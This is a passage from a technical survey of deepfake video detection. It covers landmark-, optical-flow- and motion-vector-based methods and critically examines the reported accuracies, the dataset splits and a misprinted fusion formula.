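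Their program fits an average 3D model of a face to the landmarks and estimates which way the head is pointing. It does this once with the central landmarks alone and once with the jawline included. A support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between two classes of examples, then labels the frame as real or fake based on the difference between the two estimates. Its scores, averaged over each video, gave an AUC of 0.974 on the UADFV collection, although the test set had only 14 real and 14 fake videos.

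Lutz and Bassett (2021), in *DeepFake Detection with Inconsistent Head Poses*, reproduced the good result on UADFV but not on four larger datasets. The table gives AUCs for single frames.

| Test videos | Original model | Retrained on each collection | Retrained, with corrected poses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| FaceForensics++ | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Google's Deepfake Detection Dataset | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
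| Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Celeb-DF | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The landmarks on a face lie almost in a plane, so the equations for head pose have a second solution, which places the camera behind the head, with the face seen through it. In 96% of the UADFV training frames, at least one of the two pose estimates was this impossible solution. Frames where only one estimate was wrong happened to be much more common among the fakes, which gave the SVM an easy way to tell them from real frames.

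The other reason was that every fake in UADFV shows Nicolas Cage's face. When Lutz and Bassett ran the original model on 111 authentic photographs of celebrities, about half of them of Cage, it reliably labelled the ones of Cage as fake. The pose estimates contain enough information about a face's shape to identify the person, which is a danger for any detector that uses landmark positions.

Lutz and Bassett also questioned the assumption that changing the middle of the face leaves the outer landmarks where they were. Landmark software is trained on real faces and has to handle faces partly covered by sunglasses or hair, so it tends to return a plausible face even when the picture doesn't show one. On a joke photograph in which someone had shrunk the middle of a man's face, the software moved the jawline inwards to match. It can therefore hide the mismatch that a detector is meant to find.

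### One person's habits

Agarwal and colleagues instead checked whether the person in a video moves like the person it supposedly shows. Their program measures 20 quantities in each frame. Sixteen are action units, a standard coding of facial muscle movements such as raising the inner eyebrow. The other four are two head angles, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips.

For each ten-second clip, the program calculates the correlation between every pair of the 20 measurements, which gives 190 numbers. A correlation near 1 means the two measurements rise and fall together, and a correlation near −1 means one rises as the other falls. Someone who habitually lifts their chin when opening their mouth would have a strong correlation between those two movements. A one-class SVM then learns a boundary around the person's authentic clips, without needing examples of fakes, and treats any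 clip outside it as suspect.

The table gives AUCs for telling genuine ten-second clips of Barack Obama from other videos. Its last column uses only the 29 most useful correlations.

| Compared with | All 190 correlations | Best 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Comedians impersonating Obama | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Face swaps | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Obama's own footage with a new mouth | 0.83 | 0.95 |
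| Reenactments driven by an actor | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Fakes that alter only the mouth were the hardest to detect, because the eyebrows and head still move as Obama moved them. With all 190 correlations, a threshold that accepted 1% of these fakes accepted only 30% of the genuine clips.

The improvement with 29 correlations is less impressive than it looks. Agarwal and colleagues chose the 29 using a random tenth of the clips, including every kind of fake in the table. They had cut the clips from longer videos by sliding a ten-second window forward five frames at a time, so neighbouring clips are nearly identical. Many of the test fakes must therefore have closely resembled fakes used to choose the correlations.

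The method also needs a lot of footage. Agarwal and colleagues used 12.5 hours of Obama talking. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), which starts from the same technique, describes this as practical for a few world leaders but not for most people. It also warns that mannerisms depend on the setting, since a leader may be more formal in a public address than in an unscripted interview.

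### FAMM's 66 measurements

Xin Liao and others published FAMM, short for "facial muscle motions", in 2023 to detect compressed Deepfakes on social networks. It needs no earlier footage of the person. It calculates 33 distances and 33 angles from the 68 landmarks in each frame to describe features such as the width of the mouth and the slope of an eyebrow.

The following example uses the width of a mouth, its opening, and the angle at one corner between the lines to the middle of the upper and lower lips. For a symmetrical mouth, the angle equals 2 arctan(opening / width).

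| Measurement | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Change from 1 to 2 | Change from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width in pixels | 40 | 38 | 40 | −2 | +2 |
| Opening in pixels | 10 | 16 | 12 | +6 | −4 |
| Angle at the corner | 28.1° | 45.7° | 33.4° | +17.6° | −12.3° |

One branch of FAMM passes the changes between successive frames, like those in the last two columns, to a GRU. In the example, the mouth opens by six pixels and then closes by four within a fifteenth of a second. Lips seldom reverse so quickly in speech, so the GRU could learn to treat this pattern as a sign of forgery. But the software would also produce these numbers if it misplaced the lips by a few pixels in frame 2.

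The other branch summarises the measurements over the clip with five time-series statistics and gives these to an SVM. Each branch produces a probability that the video is fake, and FAMM combines the two probabilities.

### Combining two scores

FAMM uses Dempster's rule, a formula for merging evidence from independent sources. Suppose the GRU gives a fake score of 0.7 and the SVM gives 0.6, so their scores for "real" are 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying the scores gives

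- both say fake: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- both say real: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12
- conflict: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Here it divides by 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, which gives 0.78 for fake and 0.22 for real. The formula printed in the FAMM paper divides by the conflict, 0.46, which gives 0.91 and 0.26. These add up to 1.17, so they cannot be probabilities.

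The mistake does not change which label gets the higher score for a given video, because the scores for both labels are divided by the same number, but it could change how videos rank against each other. Under Dempster's rule, a clip with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.69, and a clip with two scores of 0.5 gets 0.5. The printed formula gives them 0.24 and 0.5, which reverses their order and would affect an AUC. If the formula is only a misprint and the software uses the correct one, the published results are unaffected.

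Even the correct rule probably makes FAMM overconfident, because it treats the branches as independent when both use the same landmarks. If the software misplaces the lips, the GRU and SVM scores may both rise because of that one error, and the rule counts them as independent evidence.

*Compressed Deepfake Video Detection Based on 3D Spatiotemporal Trajectories* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that FAMM's accuracy on FaceForensics++ is 96.75% on lightly compressed video (c23) and 94.67% on heavily compressed video (c40). Xception's accuracy in the same comparison is 95.73% and 86.86%, so the two detectors are almost equal at c23, but FAMM is about eight points better at c40.

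### How LRNet steadies the landmarks

Sun, Han and colleagues (2021) introduced LRNet in *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of Deepfakes Detection through Precise Geometric Features*. It reduces jitter in the landmarks before checking for signs of forgery.

For each landmark, the program takes the small patch of picture around it and searches the next frame for the best match. This gives a predicted position. To check the prediction, the program tracks the point backwards to the earlier frame and rejects it if it lands far from where it started. It then combines the prediction with the position that the landmark software found in the new frame:

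final position = prediction + *K* × (detected position − prediction)

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *D*)

*P* is the uncertainty of the tracking, and *D* is the uncertainty of the landmark software. The program estimates *D* by dividing the movement measured by the landmark software by the movement measured by the tracking.

Suppose a mouth corner was at 100 pixels, the tracking puts it at 101 and the landmark software puts it at 103. Then *D* = 3 / 1 = 3. If *P* is 0.6, *K* is 0.6 / 3.6, or about 0.17, and the final position is 101 + 0.17 × 2, or about 101.3. This removes most of the sudden jump. The program then sets *P* for the next frame to (1 − *K*) × *P* + 0.3 = 0.8, which gives the landmark software slightly more weight if its position matches the tracking in that frame.

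LRNet passes the corrected landmarks to two bidirectional GRU networks. One receives the 136 landmark coordinates of each frame, and the other receives the change in each coordinate since the previous frame. LRNet averages the two networks' outputs for each 60-frame clip, then combines the clip results to classify the video.

LRNet has about 180,000 weights, less than a hundredth as many as Xception. Training it took 0.2 hours, compared with 21 for Xception, though preparing the videos took eight hours, compared with six.

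The correction matters most when the landmark software changes. Sun and colleagues trained LRNet on landmarks from one program, Dlib, and tested it on landmarks from another, OpenFace. Accuracy was 98.5% with corrected landmarks and 90.2% with uncorrected ones. When they trained on OpenFace and tested on Dlib, it was 98.2% with the correction and 78.4% without it. A network trained on uncorrected landmarks evidently learns some patterns specific to the tracking program as well as the movement of the face.

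### Do landmarks survive compression?

The case for FAMM depends on the claim that compression hardly changes the landmarks. Its paper supports this with normalised mutual information, which measures how well one set of values predicts another on a scale from 0 to 1. The value was about 0.996 for landmarks before and after compression. Chen and colleagues repeat the claim after plotting eye landmark positions in 100 real and 100 fake videos and finding that the curves before and after compression almost completely overlap.

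Both tests concern positions, but FAMM's GRU uses changes in the measurements, which small errors affect much more. For example, a landmark may move steadily to the right while compression shifts each estimate by less than half a pixel.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Changes between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 100.0 | 101.0 | 102.0 | 103.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |
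| After compression | 100.4 | 100.7 | 102.3 | 102.8 | 0.3, 1.6, 0.5 |

The two rows would look almost the same on a plot of positions, but the changes between frames have gone from perfectly steady to very uneven. A detector may associate this kind of movement with a fake.

Tests of LRNet show the same effect. Sun and colleagues trained it only on raw FaceForensics++ videos, then measured its accuracy on raw and c40 videos.

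| Version of LRNet | Raw | c40 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| Speeds only | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| Both | 99.7% | 91.2% |
| Both, without the Kalman filter that merges the two estimates | 98.5% | 87.2% |
| Both, without any correction | 92.8% | 84.3% |

Compression lowered the score of the network that used positions by three points and the score of the one that used speeds by 13. Positions are thus nearly as stable as the FAMM paper claims, but they are much less useful than speeds. Most of LRNet's accuracy comes from speeds, which compression disturbs considerably.

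Lower video quality still hurt landmark-based detection less than pixel-based detection. Over the same change from raw to c40, LRNet's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.957, while Xception's fell from 0.997 to 0.865. Sun and colleagues also tested several detectors on another collection, after training them on clean videos. Strong visual noise lowered LRNet's accuracy by less than one point and Xception's by nearly 12.

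It is less clear how closely c40 resembles the compression on a social network. Chen and colleagues compared c40 videos and videos compressed by social networks with the originals. The social-network versions scored worse than the c40 versions on two common measures of picture quality but much better on another. FAMM's accuracy on c40 is therefore only a rough guide to its accuracy on a particular platform.

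### Separating the head from the expression

Distances measured on a flat picture change when a head turns, even if the expression stays the same. A mouth that is 40 pixels wide from the front measures about 38 pixels when the head turns 20 degrees and about 31 at 40 degrees. A detector like FAMM has to distinguish on its own between a narrowing mouth and a turning head.

Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with FAMM's, deal with this by fitting a 3D model of a face to the 68 landmarks in every frame, so the program can rotate each face to the front before measuring it. The program measures the eyebrows, eyes and mouth to record the expression, and separately tracks the head's position along three axes and its rotation about them.

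The program turns these tracks into recurrence plots, grids that mark every pair of moments when the face was in nearly the same state. If a mouth opens steadily, only neighbouring moments match, and the marks form a band along the diagonal. If the mouth jumps between two positions in alternate frames, every second moment matches and the grid looks like a chessboard. The full method first groups measurements from several moments into one state, so two states match only if the face is also moving in a similar way. A small Transformer classifies the results, and Dempster's rule is again used to combine the scores.

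This method reached 98.48% accuracy on c23 videos and 97.47% on c40. On c40, accuracy was 91.32% with head movement alone and 92.97% with expression alone. Combining the two removed more than half of the errors made with either alone, which supports the idea that a fake face and the head do not move together quite as they should.

The 3D method's improvement over FAMM was much larger on other collections. On lightly compressed Celeb-DF videos, Chen and colleagues list 99.37% for the 3D method, 97.9% for Xception and 82.54% for FAMM. On DFDC, the figures are 93.29%, 79.35% and 80.10%, in the same order. FAMM beat Xception on heavily compressed FaceForensics++ videos but fell behind it on Celeb-DF, where the fakes are better. These comparisons are approximate because Chen and colleagues took the other detectors' results from earlier papers.

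Recognising people could also have improved the 3D method's results. Chen and colleagues describe splitting the data by video, with 80% for training, so the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. In a test on DFDC where each person appeared only in real or only in fake videos, Lutz and Bassett found that this overlap raised the head-pose method's AUC by 0.18. Without the overlap, the method did no better than chance. The benefit may be smaller for the 3D method because it uses different measurements, but a test on people absent from the training data would be more convincing.

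Recent detectors often combine landmarks with pixels. In *Spatiotemporal and Behavioral Feature-Aware Model with XceptionCapsule Fusion for Deepfake Detection*, Rajeev and Raviraj locate the face with a detailed mesh of points, then use Xception together with a capsule network (which tracks how the parts of an object are arranged) and a bidirectional LSTM. They report up to 99.31% accuracy on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF. Because Xception can achieve similar accuracy on Celeb-DF from pixels alone, it is hard to tell from this figure how much the landmarks contribute.

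### Small faces, turned faces and borrowed movement

All these methods need software to find the face. The detector in the head-pose method often finds nothing when a face is not pointing towards the camera, and the program then gives no result. Accuracy calculated only on the remaining frames would leave out the hardest ones. Blur also makes landmarks difficult to place, as Yang and colleagues found on a set of blurry fakes, where the AUC was 0.84.

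On a small face, tracking errors can be as large as the movements of interest. If a mouth opens by ten pixels in a close-up, it opens by only two when the face is a fifth of the size, and an error of one pixel is then half the movement. Some landmarks are also harder to place than others. Sun and colleagues found that the two landmark programs disagreed about five times as much on the jaw as on the eyes. A jaw has no sharp corners, so the software can slide a point along it without any visible mistake.

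Face swaps and reenactments usually copy their expressions from a real person, so the large movements have natural timing. Better tracking would not solve this problem. A detector such as FAMM or LRNet has to rely on the small error that the software adds in each frame, and forgers can reduce that error.

Celeb-DF may be an example. Its generation method smoothed the landmarks with a Kalman filter before generating the faces, much as LRNet does before classifying them. LRNet, trained on FaceForensics++, had an AUC of 0.569 on Celeb-DF, close to guessing. Smoothing probably doesn't fully explain this, because pixel-based detectors also did badly in the same comparison, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

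A model of one person's habits copes better with movement borrowed from an actor, whose mannerisms are not the target's.

Some evidence may also lie between the landmarks. *How Do Deepfakes Move* (2024) describes a detector that magnifies tiny movements in a video. In real faces, the magnified movements still follow the muscles, but in fakes, noise from the generator overwhelms these movements. The standard 68 landmarks include none on the cheeks or forehead, so a detector has to track pixels to find such noise there.

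## Optical flow and the motion vectors stored in the file

Optical flow estimates how every pixel moves between two frames, so it also measures motion between the facial landmarks. This takes far more computation than tracking 68 landmarks, so some researchers instead use the motion vectors that the encoder already stored in the file. Both methods work without a face in the frame, so researchers also use them to look for generated video.

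### From two frames to a picture of movement

Flow software usually assumes that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. Saikia, Dholaria and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM model for Video Deepfake Detection*, derive the standard equation from this assumption:

*au* + *bv* + *c* = 0

Here *u* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical movement in pixels per frame. The other three numbers are measured from the video. *a* and *b* are the change in brightness per pixel across and down the frame, and *c* is the change in brightness at the same pixel from one frame to the next. If the picture gets 4 levels brighter with each pixel to the right, is uniform vertically, and darkens by 8 levels at this pixel by the next frame, then 4*u* − 8 = 0 and the movement is two pixels to the right. The vertical movement could be anything, because one equation can't determine two unknowns. Software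 therefore also assumes that neighbouring pixels move alike, or uses a neural network trained on scenes with known movement.

Optical flow gives two numbers per pixel, but a CNN pretrained on photographs takes three colour values. *Deepfake Video Detection through Optical Flow based CNN* (Amerini, Galteri and colleagues, 2019) converts the direction of movement into a hue and its speed into the strength of the colour. If ten pixels per frame gives full strength, movements of two and three pixels to the right have the same hue at strengths of 20% and 30%. An ordinary image classifier can then detect patterns in the coloured picture.

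### A face that slips against its head

Suppose a head moves right at two pixels per frame. In the second frame, a landmark error makes the software paste the swapped face one pixel too far to the right, and in the third frame the face is back in the correct place. The table shows the horizontal flow at five points along one row of pixels.

| | Wall | Ear | Cheek outside the mask | Cheek inside the mask | Nose | Step at the mask's edge |
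|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real face, frames 1 to 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Swapped face, frames 1 to 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Swapped face, frames 2 to 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.9 |

The largest step in every row is between the wall and the ear, where two separate objects meet. The step in the middle of the cheek is suspicious because skin doesn't slide past itself. A CNN can find that step in a single flow image, but the change of sign from one pair of frames to the next is visible only in a sequence, which is a reason to add an LSTM.

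In real flow fields, the step spreads over several pixels because flow estimation assumes that neighbouring pixels move alike. Blending the edge of the mask also spreads the step. Smoothing the landmarks, as was done for Celeb-DF, reduces the slip itself.

### Flow detectors on face swaps

Amerini and colleagues estimated flow with a CNN called PWC-Net and classified each flow image separately. They took random 224 by 224 pixel squares from a larger area around the face and retrained only the later layers of two pretrained CNNs, VGG16 and ResNet50. They used 720 FaceForensics++ videos for training and 120 for testing. On Face2Face, the only manipulation for which they gave results, VGG16 was 81.6% accurate and ResNet50 was 75.5%. MesoInception-4 had already classified 93.4% of single Face2Face frames correctly from their pixels, on an earlier version of the collection, so flow alone seems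 to be weaker evidence than pixels.

In Amerini and colleagues' example, the flow around the chin is noisier in the real video than in the fake, the opposite of what we would expect if the fake face trembled. This is possibly because generated skin has little fine texture, so the flow software fills the area with the movement of its surroundings. A flow detector may therefore be partly measuring blur.

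The same team's follow-up, *Optical Flow based CNN for detection of unlearnt deepfake manipulations* (Caldelli, Galteri and colleagues, 2021), reports that optical flow detects fakes about as accurately as frame-based detectors do. It also reports that flow is more robust on kinds of forgery absent from the training data, and that combining it with frame-based detectors is useful.

Saikia and colleagues added two LSTM layers. They cropped faces to 112 by 112 pixels, converted the optical flow between consecutive crops into colour images and passed these through a pretrained CNN. They also tested the system with one part removed.

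| Classifier on flow images | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM only | 47.7% | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| CNN only | 89.2% | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| CNN and LSTM | 91.2% | 79.5% | 66.3% |

The LSTM lowered accuracy on two of the three collections. Its two-point gain on FaceForensics++ is also doubtful, because accuracy changed erratically with the number of frames, from 86.7% with 50 frames to 83.2% with 60 and 91.2% with 70. Saikia and colleagues report the best figure for each collection. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have chosen the number of frames from the test results.

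Researchers now apply similar designs to generated video. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) includes a branch that passes optical flow through a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM to find broken movement at object edges and abrupt changes of speed. *MotionPhys* (2026) instead tracks selected points through 48 frames and feeds measurements of their paths to a small classifier.

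### The encoder's cheapest match

An H.264 file already contains a motion vector for most blocks outside its I-frames, but the encoder chose those vectors to save space. *Generalized Local Optimality for Video Steganalysis in Motion Vector Domain* (2021) sets out the cost that the encoder minimises:

*J* = *D* + λ*R*, with λ = √(0.85 × 2^((QP − 12)/3))

*D* is the difference between the block and its match, summed over the pixels. *R* is the number of bits needed to store the vector. The encoder predicts each vector from those of neighbouring blocks and stores only the difference, so a vector similar to its neighbours' takes few bits. The weight λ is about 3.3 at a QP of 23 and 23.4 at a QP of 40.

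Suppose a patch of cheek has moved three pixels to the right while the blocks around it have stayed still.

| Candidate vector | Pixel difference | Bits | Cost at QP 23 | Cost at QP 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels, the true movement | 120 | 10 | 153 | 354 |
| Zero, like the neighbours | 180 | 2 | 187 | 227 |

At a quantization parameter (QP) of 23, the encoder stores the true movement of a cheek, but at 40 it stores a vector of zero and uses the residual to correct the picture, so the vectors show no movement. The same footage can therefore have different motion vectors after each compression.

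According to *VOCA* (2026), vectors are most likely to differ from true movement in areas with little texture, repeated patterns or strong motion blur. Smooth skin is one such area. The vectors are also coarse. *CodingHomo* (2025) explains that H.264 can divide a block of 16 by 16 pixels into pieces as small as 4 by 4, choosing the most efficient division, and that all the pixels in a piece share one vector. A vector can point to a frame several steps away, so a long one may mean fast movement or just a distant reference frame.

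Grönquist, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Temporally-Aware DeepFake Detection using H.264 Motion Vectors*, measured the error in H.264 motion vectors on scenes from the animated film Sintel, for which the true movement is known. The average error was 2.19 pixels, compared with 0.60 for RAFT, a neural network for optical flow that was trained on the same film. Zouein, Vibhoothi and Kokaram (2025), in *AV1 Motion Vector Fidelity and Application for Efficient Optical Flow*, found that the accuracy of vectors in newer codecs depends on the encoder's settings. They use AV1 vectors as a first guess for RAFT to refine, which takes less time than running RAFT without one.

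### Motion vectors as evidence of a face swap

Grönquist and colleagues argue that the noise in motion vectors may help detect fakes, because face-swapping programs aren't designed to reproduce it. They cropped the vectors to the face and enlarged the result to 224 by 224 pixels. Each position has four values: the horizontal and vertical components of one vector to an earlier frame and one to a later frame.

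Two further values form an "information mask", which marks blocks the encoder stored without a motion vector. Without the mask, such a block and a motionless one would both appear as zeros. A small CNN, MobileNetV3, scores each frame, and the detector averages the scores of 100 random frames.

They trained a separate network on each of five kinds of fake in c23 FaceForensics++ videos. The table gives the share of fakes each network recognised. Its last column gives the false-positive rate of the version with vectors and mask.

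| Kind of fake | RAFT flow | Vectors to earlier frames | All vectors | Vectors and mask | Real videos called fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 67.9% | 72.0% | 77.6% | 83.5% | 13.9% |
| Face2Face | 66.0% | 66.9% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 21.1% |
| FaceShifter | 64.1% | 72.9% | 68.2% | 75.3% | 24.4% |
| FaceSwap | 63.3% | 71.0% | 77.9% | 81.2% | 16.8% |
| NeuralTextures | 61.4% | 71.6% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 30.4% |

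Detection worked better with the motion vectors than with RAFT's flow on every kind of fake, even though the vectors measure movement less accurately, so the network must be using something besides movement. The mask, which added three to seven points, marks places where the encoder found no worthwhile match. It is therefore partly a compression trace, like the block counts that reveal double encoding. A generated face pasted into compressed footage could change both the mask and the vectors even if it moved realistically.

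Neither motion vectors nor optical flow improved on ordinary frames. A network that used only pixels was about 96% accurate, and adding either input changed that by less than a percentage point. Grönquist and colleagues attribute this to the dataset being too easy for pixel-based networks. Their experiment doesn't show that motion vectors help a detector that already analyses the picture.

They also report that motion-based networks detect unfamiliar kinds of fake better than pixel-based ones, but their detection rates are still low. When trained on DeepFakes, the version with vectors and mask recognised only 23% to 36% of each of the other four kinds. The RAFT version recognised 32% to 44%, with more false alarms.

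Using the stored vectors takes far less computation than estimating optical flow. For a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, RAFT needs about 1.9 trillion operations, while converting the stored vectors into network input takes 1.3 million. The whole detector speeds up by much less, because it must also decode the video, find the face and run the classifier. The stored vectors are also coarse, with only ten full blocks across a face 160 pixels wide.

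### Subtracting frames instead of tracking movement

Subtracting one frame from the next also reveals change and requires no search for matches. In *3D differential decomposition for video deepfake detection with identity suppression*, Gao, Micheletto and colleagues (2026) treat a clip as a block of pixels with three directions: time, height and width. They subtract each frame from the one after it, and separately do the same for neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns. They can then subtract the differences from one another, up to six times in all.

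The table follows the brightness of one pixel through five frames.

| | Steady change | Flickering change |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 | 50, 53, 53, 57, 57 |
| First difference | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 0, 4, 0 |
| Second difference | 0, 0, 0 | −3, 4, −4 |
| Third difference | 0, 0 | 7, −8 |

Steady change disappears after two subtractions, while flicker grows. Random camera noise also grows. If the noise in each frame is independent, three subtractions make it about 4.5 times as strong, so too many subtractions can hide the evidence in noise.

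Gao and colleagues stack the differences from 16 frames into one large picture and give it to ResNet-18, an ordinary image CNN. The first subtraction between frames already removes most of the visible face. They intended this, because the network is less likely to memorise people if its input doesn't show whose face it is.

| Input, trained and tested on all five FaceForensics++ manipulations | AUC |
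|---|---|
| Unaltered frames | 0.916 |
| Differences in time, five subtractions | 0.969 |
| All directions, one to six subtractions combined | 0.982 |

The gain didn't appear in every dataset. On Celeb-DF, unaltered frames gave an AUC of 0.995, while differences in time gave at most 0.984. On DFDC, three subtractions in time raised the AUC from 0.913 to 0.949.

When Gao and colleagues trained the combined version on one kind of fake and tested it on the other four, its average AUC was only 0.61 to 0.73, depending on the training set. In the same test, a detector built on CLIP, a large network trained on images and captions, scored 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained the combined version on c23 videos and tested it on c40 videos, its AUC was 0.69.

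Differences between rows or columns transferred to other kinds of fake more reliably than differences over time. They beat unaltered frames in 18 of 20 comparisons, while differences over time did so in 14. Much of the method's value may therefore come from sharpening texture within a frame. Only the simplest form of the method needs little computation, as the combined version runs 18 networks and needs about 525 billion operations per clip.

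### A verdict after 16 frames

*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) uses motion vectors to detect generated video while it is still arriving. The program reduces the vectors in each GOP of 16 frames to 13 numbers. Four describe the overall motion and nine describe its spatial frequencies. A classifier turns these numbers into a score. The program keeps the highest score so far and labels the clip as generated once that score crosses a threshold.

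A detector that scores motion vectors was tested on about 27,000 GenVidBench clips, all re-encoded with the same H.264 settings. Each test used a generator left out of the training data. The detector's AUC fell from 0.80 after the first group of pictures (GOP), about half a second of video, to 0.64 at the end of the clips. A larger model that examines pixels also declined, from 0.86 to 0.76. Scoring the vectors takes about 100,000 multiply-add operations per GOP, compared with 18 billion for the pixel model. The program still took about 33 milliseconds per GOP, partly because it obtained the vectors through an ordinary decoder.

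More video lowered the AUC because a clip's highest score cannot fall as GOPs are added, so each extra GOP is another chance for a false alarm. The generated clips in GenVidBench are also shorter than the real ones. Suppose each GOP has a 3% chance of crossing the threshold in a real clip and a 10% chance in a generated one.

| | Real clip | Generated clip |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged after 1 GOP | 3% | 10% |
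| Flagged after 4 GOPs, when the generated clip ends | 11% | 34% |
| Flagged after 16 GOPs, when the real clip ends | 39% | 34% |

By the end, the program would flag real clips more often than generated ones, even though each GOP of generated video is more suspicious. Cakiroglu and colleagues found an AUC of 0.68 at every point on another set, where real and generated clips had equal lengths. On the original clips, averaging the GOP scores instead of keeping the highest gave an AUC of 0.885, so the later GOPs contained useful evidence.

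They kept the maximum because it controls false alarms no matter when the test stops. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of real clips exceed it by their last GOP. The maximum never falls, so a clip that crosses the threshold early is still above it at the end and is already counted in that 5%. The measured false alarm rate was 3.9%. It rose to 6.8% on a second collection, because the guarantee holds only for videos like those used to set the threshold.

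The full-length AUC of 0.64 could mostly reflect differences between collections, because Cakiroglu and colleagues got 0.63 when they scored real clips against other real clips, where a fair test would give 0.5. The AUC of 0.80 after one GOP is well above 0.63, but some of it may still depend on generated clips moving less than real ones. The researchers could rule out this shortcut only for the easier generators.

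The program can also pass uncertain clips, those just below the threshold, to the pixel model. Sending 15% of clips raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.78 and took about a seventh of the computation of running the pixel model on every clip. Sending 89% lowered accuracy to 0.69 because the pixel model overturned many correct decisions. On a smaller set, with real and generated clips weighted equally, the motion vectors alone were right only 63% of the time, so a platform could use them for a first pass but hardly for a final decision.

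### Change that movement can't explain

Umar, Sahar and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Advection Deficit*, use optical flow to predict the next frame and measure what the prediction misses. They first pass each frame through the encoder network of an image autoencoder, which gives a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. They shift the grid along the flow estimated by RAFT and compare it with the grid of the next frame. The deficit is

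(squared difference between the next grid and the shifted grid) / (squared difference between the next grid and the unshifted grid)

If the estimated flow moves a row of four values, 0, 4, 0, 0, one place to the right, the shifted row is 0, 0, 4, 0. If the next frame contains 0, 0, 3, 1, the top of the fraction is 1 + 1 = 2 and the bottom is 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, so the deficit is 0.08. Genuine footage scores much higher, about 0.43 on average in one test, because flow estimates contain errors and moving objects uncover background that no earlier frame showed. Swapping two neighbouring frames in those clips raised the average to 0.71.

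On 519 real clips and 448 from seven generators, the deficit alone gave an AUC of 0.79, and combining it with three other measurements of change gave 0.83. The most convincing test used 166 real clips paired with generated versions of the same scenes, and there the deficit alone gave 0.76. The AUC was higher, 0.94, on clips from the generator Open-Sora, but those had no matching real scenes, so differences between the collections may have raised it.

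The method needs visible movement and closely spaced frames. The combined version had an AUC of 0.89 on clips with fast motion and 0.70 on nearly still ones. In a pilot test on 64 clips, the AUC for the deficit alone fell from 0.84 at 30 frames per second to 0.50 at 10. At a setting that caught about 91% of clips from one generator, the combined version also wrongly flagged 26% of real clips.

On 200 FaceForensics++ clips, the AUC was 0.55 for the deficit alone and 0.56 for the combination, neither clearly better than guessing. Umar and colleagues point out that a face manipulation leaves much of the surrounding scene authentic. If the face accounts for a tenth of the change in a frame, and a swap raises the unexplained change there by half, the deficit for the whole frame rises from 0.43 to 0.45. That difference is easily lost in the variation among genuine clips. If the whole frame were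 generated and had the same fault throughout, the deficit would rise to about 0.65. This is why Grönquist and colleagues and Amerini and colleagues restrict their measurements to the face.

Low motion may be another cause besides dilution. People talking to a camera move little, and on low-motion clips the deficit alone reached only 0.66 even for generated video. Repeating the FaceForensics++ test on face crops would distinguish between the two explanations, but Umar and colleagues did not do this.

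## What the reported accuracies measure

A detector's accuracy applies only to the clips used to measure it. If every real clip in a collection had 300 frames and every fake had 16, a program that only counted frames would be 100% accurate on that collection, but it would label any short phone recording a fake. Several public benchmarks come close to this case. A detector can also score well because its test clips closely resemble its training clips.

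### Frames and people on both sides of the split

Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical. If a researcher pools the frames of all videos and puts a random 80% into the training set, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains at least one of a test frame's two neighbours (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). A network can then label the test frame by matching it to a memorised neighbour. The usual precaution, described in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026), is to split by video and keep each real video in the same set as every fake made from it.

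Splitting by video still allows the same person to appear in both the training and test sets. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Identity Leakage*, found that networks trained only to separate real from fake also learn who is in the picture, and that this makes them perform worse on new data. A network trained on a face swap of the same two people can use their identities to label a test fake correctly without detecting any flaw in it.

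The official test lists of Celeb-DF and its successor, Celeb-DF++, split the data by video, and every test fake shows someone who also appears in the training data. Most of these fakes are made from a real video in the training set, so the room and clothing may match too. *Pulse or Provenance?* (2026) measures the effect of this overlap on Celeb-DF++. A CLIP-based detector scored 0.759 when the training fakes with the same pair of people as a test fake were removed, and 0.819 when an equal number of random items were removed instead, so the overlap seems to have added about 0.06. The official split doesn't bias every detector in the same direction, so rankings on it are hard to interpret. The FaceForensics++ split avoids this overlap by keeping paired source videos together.

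*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses DeepSpeak, a dataset with well over 10,000 videos in each version but only about 200 people. Its official training and test sets have no people in common, but it has no validation set. Choosing validation videos at random from the training set would have put the same faces in both, so the study set aside all the videos of certain people for validation.

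### Real and fake clips from different sources

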